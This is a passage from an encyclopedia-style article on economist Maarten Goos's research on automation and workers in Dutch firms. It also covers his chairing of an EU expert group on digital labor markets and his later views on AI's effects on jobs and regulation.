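The income loss grew steadily from about 1% of annual earnings in the year of the event to 3% in the fifth year. Dutch workers' earnings normally grew by 1.6% a year, so the average incumbent's fifth-year loss equaled almost two years of growth. The loss may have taken time to build partly because permanent contracts make dismissal expensive. Firms may also need time to put a new system into use after paying for it.

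An earlier abstract of the study, titled *Automatic Reaction*, contrasts this slow process with mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses at least 30% of its workers at once. Automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs did, both at the affected firms and in the workforce overall.

Workers who stayed employed did not earn noticeably less per day, whether they remained at the firm or found another job. After a mass layoff, by contrast, people tend to return to work at lower pay, in the Netherlands as elsewhere. The researchers therefore attribute the income loss mainly to time out of work. But thirteen days is less than 4% of a year, while the total loss is 10% of a year's earnings. Some of the difference may come from cuts in daily pay too small for the study to detect, or from higher-paid workers losing more days. The data also do not include hours, so they cannot distinguish a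 cut in hours from a cut in the hourly wage.

The averages also include everyone who stayed. Only a few percent more workers left each year than would have otherwise, and many of them presumably found work quickly. The people who were unemployed for a long time must have lost several times the average.

Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. The increase in benefits came entirely from unemployment insurance. Nearly everyone with three years at a firm was entitled to it, for up to 38 months during most of the period. Early retirement was rare, so a rise of 0.3 percentage points was an 18% increase. Self-employment rose by the same amount from a higher starting point, but was too uncommon to replace much of the lost earnings.

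People who had been with the firm for less than three years lost nothing on average. They may have been more adaptable, having had less time to acquire skills useful only at that firm. Or the firm may have hired some of them because it was about to automate, in which case their outcomes are weak evidence about the effects of automation.

The estimated income loss was 8% of a year's earnings in the earlier abstract, 11% in the September 2019 draft, 10% in the July 2020 draft and 9% in the published version of *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* These differences are modest and the general finding did not change, but they are a reason not to read much into the exact figure.

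### Which workers, and which firms

In the 2020 draft, losses seemed somewhat larger among older workers, people with low pay for their age and employees of smaller firms, but the differences were not always statistically clear. The published article reports larger effects in smaller firms and among older and middle-educated workers.

The result for middle-educated workers is the study's closest link to job polarization, since many of them presumably had middle-paid jobs, but the link is indirect. According to the draft, the Dutch records included education for only a small part of the workforce, mainly younger and highly educated people, and did not include occupations. The study therefore could not test whether people in routine jobs lost more than their colleagues, which is what Goos's earlier work would predict.

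Small and large firms also differed in total employment after automating. The Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025), summarizing the published article, reports that firms with fewer than 500 workers had about 20% lower employment four years after automating. In larger firms the fall was small and not statistically significant, while wages rose by about 5%. A few percent more incumbents leaving each year can hardly explain a 20% fall, so smaller firms probably also hired fewer people. A study of existing staff cannot measure the losses to people who would otherwise have got those jobs.

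The study also does not follow workers at competing firms, who may lose their jobs if an automating rival takes business from them, or people who find work because automation has made something cheaper. It measures the cost of adjustment for people who already had a stable job, so Bessen and his coauthors do not claim that automation reduces employment overall.

### Why computers looked different

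The researchers then repeated the analysis for computers, using a separate survey of firms' hardware spending. The two surveys had 25,107 firms in common, and about half of these spent three times their usual amount per worker on computers in at least one year. In a typical spike, spending rose from about €400 per worker to €2,500.

Incumbent workers at these firms lost no measurable income and were no more likely to leave or to spend time out of work. Because firms often bought computers and automation services around the same time, the researchers looked at each kind of event on its own. The losses from automation became slightly larger, and the effect of computers remained close to zero.

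This result can be reconciled with Goos's earlier papers, in which computers are a standard example of a technology that replaces routine work, in at least three ways. The hardware survey leaves out software, which is what takes over a clerk's tasks. Most firms already had computers by 2000, so many of these purchases were probably replacements or upgrades. Clerical jobs can also disappear through retirement and reduced hiring, without dismissals. The study shows that spending on technology is not in itself a sign that a firm's existing workers will suffer, but it does not establish which of these explanations is right.

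### Technology and job endings in the workplace

*Technology implementation within enterprises and job ending among employees* (ten Berge, Lippényi and colleagues, 2020), another Utrecht study, addressed a similar question with different collaborators. It used a large Dutch panel linking employees to their employers to examine whether jobs were more likely to end when a workplace introduced new technology, and whether this depended on a worker's education, age and length of service. It also considered the role of unions, which the paper with Bessen did not cover. Jannes ten Berge continued this research in his doctoral thesis, *Technological change and work* (2021), which Goos co-supervised.

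### After a plant closure

In a third study, Goos returned to the routine content of work, this time studying individuals. Goos, Rademakers and Röttger (2021), in *Routine-Biased technical change*, followed workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed. His coauthor Emilie Rademakers earned her doctorate at KU Leuven and is now an assistant professor at Utrecht. She is also affiliated with TPRI and receives funding from Instituut Gak.

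A closure is useful for this kind of research because everyone has to look for work, whatever their skills. When a firm dismisses only some of its staff, it may keep the best workers, so those who leave are a poor guide to how the others would have fared.

A year and a half after the closure, the workers who had found new jobs were doing less routine work than before, as routine-biased technological change predicts. But they also earned less, and their contracts were less permanent. Less routine work is therefore not necessarily better, which fits the earlier finding that many of the lowest-paid jobs are non-routine.

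These results apply only to people who found work again. If employers preferred applicants who were already good at non-routine tasks, the change in the kind of work could partly reflect who got hired. Pay also fell, whereas daily wages held up in the Dutch automation study. That may be because a closure puts many people with similar experience on the local job market at once, while automation displaces them gradually.

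The plant's closure agreement had also offered early retirement based on age alone. Goos and his coauthors found that this significantly reduced employment, because some of the older workers who stopped working were competent at non-routine tasks and could have been useful elsewhere. They criticize the policy for ignoring what the workers could do. Early retirement was also one of the ways people left work after automation in the Dutch study, but at the plant it was a negotiated policy.

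## Advice to governments and public statements on AI and work, 2018 to 2026

Goos had been advising governments on job losses for some years before the plant closure study came out in 2021. His most prominent role was chairing a High-Level Expert Group that advised the European Commission on how digital technology was changing labor markets. The Commission announced the group on May 7, 2018.

### The expert group and its report

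The Commission chose ten members from more than 80 applicants, according to Vince-Archer (2018), in *SPRU innovation expert appointed to high-level European Commission group*. Besides Goos, they included Maria Savona, an economist of innovation at the University of Sussex; Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies online work; and Gary Shaughnessy, chair of the insurer Zurich's foundation. Their brief covered skills, labor law, inequality, social security and taxation. They first met on September 18, 2018, and planned four more meetings. Their report was due by the end of February 2019, and they delivered it, at about 50 pages, on April 8.

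The European Commission's *Final report of the High-Level Expert Group* (2019) lists nine recommendations under three headings: a skilled workforce, new labor relations and a new social contract.

The proposals on skills assume that people will have to keep learning throughout their careers. The group wanted each worker to have a personal learning account for digital skills that they would keep when they changed jobs. It left the contributions, the eligible spending and the tax treatment for later, though these largely determine who would benefit. It also wanted more career counseling, and proposed that employment services and temporary work agencies pay for on-the-job training, especially for low-skilled workers and those at risk of automation, and recover the cost from the employers who benefit. This arrangement could help where employers hesitate to train people who may soon leave.

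On labor relations, the group recommended doing more to prevent stress and mental illness at work. Zurich's *The High-Level Expert Group on The Impact of the Digital Transformation* (2019) gives some of the reasons: working lives are getting longer, and stress from job insecurity is likely to fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. The group also wanted freelancers and others in non-standard work to have the same access to government services and credit as employees. Its third proposal was to revive negotiation between workers and employers in the platform economy, where apps and websites match workers with customers. Few platform workers belong to unions, but many already discuss their work in social media groups. The expert group suggested that unions, employers and platforms join them in moderated online discussions.

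The group's most ambitious proposals concern social protection. Lehdonvirta explained in *A new social contract* (2019) that most schemes assume a person is either in a standard job or unemployed. For example, a courier whose earnings fell from €2,000 one month to €800 the next would not be unemployed, so ordinary unemployment insurance might pay nothing. The group proposed protection that does not depend on employment status, possibly including "underemployment insurance" to smooth out such swings. It also proposed a Digital Single Window, through which platforms would report workers' earnings to the authorities in a standard format. Workers would have less paperwork, and small platforms would not have to deal with each country separately. The last proposal was to compensate workers and consumers when their data make a firm more valuable.

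Unions had instead called for stable contracts and less precarious work at a hearing on January 11, 2019, according to the European public service unions' federation (EPSU, 2019). Lehdonvirta acknowledged that extending protection to non-standard work might be controversial, but argued that resisting such work would deny benefits to people who are often already marginalized. Neutral protection would also remove one reason to hire contractors, their lower cost in social contributions, but only if clients pay the contributions. Contractors who must pay their own remain cheap to hire.

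### What happened to the proposals

Marianne Thyssen, the employment commissioner, said the report confirmed that the Commission was on the right path. In the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Digitaliseringens virkninger på arbeidsmarkedet*, she pointed to a directive on transparent and predictable working conditions and a recommendation on access to social protection, which the Commission had already drafted when the report came out. The report therefore did not mark a sharp change in EU policy, and later measures that resemble the group's proposals are not evidence of its influence.

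The EU has taken several such measures. In July 2020 the European Commission included individual learning accounts in its skills agenda, which the training network ALL DIGITAL welcomed in *The EC Updated Skills Agenda includes Individual Learning Accounts* (2020). In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform work, with rules on employment status and management by algorithm. It has also passed a Data Governance Act and a Data Act, but these mainly cover sharing data, not paying workers for it. Goos and Savona wrote in 2024 that European policymakers had explored the Digital Single Window further but had yet to carry out some of the other proposals.

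Algorithmic management outside the platform economy is still under debate. In late 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a dedicated proposal on AI and algorithmic management at work, according to *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026). The Parliament also worried that AI might eliminate some entry-level jobs, through which many people enter the labor market.

### The argument of the policy papers

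Goos set out his own reasoning in three papers from the same period. In *The impact of technological progress on labour markets* (Goos, 2018), in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, he started from job polarization. He argued that technology changes which workers firms need and what consumers buy, and that the two effects together produce winners and losers. He therefore ended with policies for sharing the gains broadly.

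The other two papers argue that the main problem is moving people between jobs, and that a general shortage of work is much less likely. The first was a June 2019 review for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. In *The Impact of Technological Innovation on the Future of Work* (Goos, Arntz and colleagues, 2019), the authors used a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which technology affects the demand for labor in four ways:

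- Displacement: machines take over tasks from people, which reduces demand for labor.
- Productivity: costs and prices fall, customers buy more, and firms need more workers.
- Capital accumulation: someone has to produce, install and maintain the new machines.
- Reinstatement: new tasks appear that people do.

Total employment falls only if displacement outweighs the other three. In Europe, computers seem to have raised employment. One study in the review estimated that computerization displaced 9.6 million jobs between 1999 and 2010, but that the growth it brought led to a net gain of 11.6 million. The evidence on robots is less reassuring. In Germany, each additional robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but growth in services made up for them. In the United States, each robot reduced local employment by about six workers, and a study of six EU countries also found a net loss.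 Goos and his coauthors concluded that technology had so far had little effect on the number of jobs but a large effect on the mix of jobs.

They were also skeptical of a famous estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American workers were in jobs at risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, but when Melanie Arntz and others allowed for differences in what people in the same occupation do, the share fell to 9%.

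The third paper, *Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), is a guide for policymakers published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It takes the point about tasks further. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Computers have been doing parts of accountants' work since 1954, when General Electric automated its payroll, but accountants still have plenty of work.

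Partial automation can still destroy jobs, depending on demand. If a machine halves the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, employment rises when sales triple but falls by a quarter when sales grow by only half. American textile mills automated steadily throughout the nineteenth century while employing more and more people, because cloth got cheaper and people who owned very few clothes bought much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes. Mills kept automating at about the same rate, but lower prices no longer raised sales enough to make up for the labor saved, and employment fell from 400,000 in 1940 to under 20,000.

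Bessen and colleagues also used their Dutch study of automating firms to estimate how many workers leave their jobs because of automation. About 9% of long-serving workers were at a firm that automated in a given year, and up to 13% of those left over the next five years because of it. Multiplying the two gives about 1% of such workers a year. By comparison, about 4% of all workers lost their jobs each year because their employers were in economic trouble. They recommended retraining, help with relocation and temporary income support, and criticized noncompete agreements, which stop people from taking their skills to a rival firm. They thought a universal basic income was a response to mass unemployment, which had not happened.

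This was sensible advice on the evidence of the time. Its argument about demand has held up better than its argument about tasks, because it applies to any technology that lowers prices. The argument about tasks depends on what machines can't do, and the guide relied heavily on the example of loan officers, who judge a business using experience and information that comes in no standard form. The guide described mass unemployment as unlikely "at least for the next several decades." Within four years, Goos was describing a technology that could learn the kind of judgment loan officers use.

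### Other advisory work

When Utrecht University appointed Goos in 2015, he was also working with the International Labour Organization, the European Commission and the Asian Development Bank, according to the university. After the expert group finished, he helped the Commission prepare a discussion of digital technology and jobs at its Digital Assembly in June 2019. His report on it, *Digitalisation and the Future of Work*, came out that September, according to the European Commission's *Digital Assembly 2019* (2019).

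His later posts are in the Netherlands. His Tilburg University profile lists him as an academic partner of the CPB and as an adviser to the Goldschmeding Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with work and the economy. Both posts run from September 2024 to September 2027. From January to December 2024 he also advised the NVAO, which accredits degree programs in the Netherlands and Flanders.

### AI and the end of the routine rule

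Goos's fullest statement on AI is *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), an editorial he wrote with Savona to introduce a special issue of the journal *Research Policy*. They released it as a working paper (Goos and Savona, 2023) on November 23, 2023, and the journal put the final version online on January 13, 2024.

The editorial revises the premise of his earlier research. Ordinary software could not do many non-routine tasks because people cannot explain how they do them. Machine learning removes this limit because the system learns from examples. A program trained on many past diagnoses can pick up patterns that no doctor has put into words.

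AI could therefore automate non-routine work in low-paid jobs, high-paid jobs or both. Goos and Savona concluded that employment will shift toward high-paid jobs if AI takes over mostly low-paid non-routine work, and toward low-paid jobs if it takes over mostly high-paid work. Either way, job polarization, the pattern for which Goos became known, might not continue.

They used a 2020 study by Michael Webb as evidence on which jobs are exposed. Webb compared descriptions of job tasks with the text of patents. A doctor's tasks include "diagnose a patient's condition," so patents that mention diagnosing conditions count toward a doctor's exposure. People in middle-wage occupations were the most exposed to older software, while those in high-skilled occupations, including chemical engineers and optometrists, were the most exposed to AI. Webb's method measures what inventors were trying to do,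 and exposed jobs will not necessarily shrink.

More than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had occupations that did not exist in 1940, and Goos and Savona thought that even an AI as capable as humans would probably create many new jobs. That prediction is the weakest step in the editorial. From 1940 to 2018, people did the new tasks because machines could not, but an AI that learns new tasks as easily as people do could take many of them.

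### Opportunities, regulation and job quality

Goos gave a less technical version of these views in two filmed interviews, a short class for the Dutch Society for Social Security and a student podcast, both online by May 2024. Utrecht University's *Artificial Intelligence and labour market developments* summarizes both. He saw more opportunities than threats in AI, because technology has raised living standards throughout history, but he said that Europe "definitely" needed to regulate it. He asked, "Why not develop AI that complements workers instead of automating processes and work?"

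His main worry in the first interview was the quality of the new jobs. In distribution centers and parcel delivery, algorithms largely direct the work, and lower-skilled staff are under heavy pressure. Algorithms also make it easier for a company to supervise people it does not employ, and so to rely on subcontractors, agencies and the self-employed. The editorial cites research by David Weil showing that subcontractors then compete on cost, which pushes down wages and makes work less safe. Goos said that governments and regulators had a clear responsibility here, since compliance with labor law was already under pressure.

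In another interview, undated but from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he described AI he would like to see. According to Utrecht University's *AI is everywhere (soon)!*, his examples included a virtual textbook that follows each student's progress, and an assistant that does the paperwork for staff at the Dutch unemployment agency so that they have time to talk to people. He also warned that an algorithm trained on the decisions of managers who discriminated will discriminate too. More hopefully, the editorial cites a finding by Danielle Li and others that a résumé-screening algorithm could improve both the quality and the diversity of the people invited to interview. The algorithm sometimes selected applicants from under-represented groups to learn how good they were, which led to the improvement.

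Goos's figures for AI adoption are now old. In the podcast he said that 3–4% of American firms, mainly large ones, had adopted AI and that 25–30% of workers were exposed to it. The editorial gives 3.2% for American firms, from a 2019 survey, and 7% for EU firms in 2020. All the survey figures predate ChatGPT. By 2025, 43% of Dutch adults in paid work were using AI at work, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026). This figure counts people rather than firms, so it can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure growth, but it shows that using AI at work is no longer unusual. In the same survey, 41% of workers thought AI could do part of their job and 4% expected it to take over the whole job.

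Goos also cites the American survey as evidence that firms left to themselves will automate too much. Among companies using AI, those employing 55% of the workers said they had adopted it to automate existing processes, compared with 32% for specialized software and 23% for cloud computing. However, the share citing better products or services as a reason for adopting AI was 80%, so automation was a common motive but not the main one.

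### Can governments steer technology?

The complementary AI that Goos wants may be very hard to get. The same system can complement one worker and replace another. A program that searches legal documents helps a lawyer and takes over hours of a paralegal's work. The editorial reports that occupations tend to be exposed to both effects or to neither, so a regulator has no obvious way to tell good systems from bad ones in advance. Even a tool that only makes people faster will eliminate jobs if customers do not buy more, as happened in the textile mills. Much of the technology also comes from Silicon Valley, and European unions and governments have little say over its design.

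Goos has conceded part of this. In the undated interview he called for a debate among unions, employers and government, but added that "there are no instruments yet to give us the switches to turn."

The editorial contains the beginnings of a reply, which is to influence how workplaces use AI instead of trying to control what developers build. Goos and Savona cite a study by Filippo Belloc and others that used a model and a large sample of European workers, and found a lower risk of automation where employees had formal representation. Staff who help redesign their own jobs can push for uses of AI that leave them with worthwhile work. The evidence is suggestive at best, since workplaces with representatives may differ in other ways. Goos and Savona also note that representation may become less effective as more people work for themselves, a trend that also worried the expert group in 2019.

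Other research gives this approach some support. According to a report summarized in EU Neighbours South's *Work in the digital era*, regulation and collective bargaining strongly shape how technology affects workers. The report also found that upgrading had been more common across the EU than job polarization. Emilie Rademakers, Goos's coauthor on the plant closure study, made a similar case in Pensioenfederatie's April 2025 interview *De uitkomst van technologie is een beleidskeuze* ("The outcome of technology is a policy choice").

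The debate Goos asked for has at least begun. Dutch unions and employers worked together on *AI en werk* (2025), the Social and Economic Council's (SER) advice to the government. In July 2026 the Commission said it would set up a new High-Level Expert Group, this time on AI and the labor market, according to the news service mind HR (2026).
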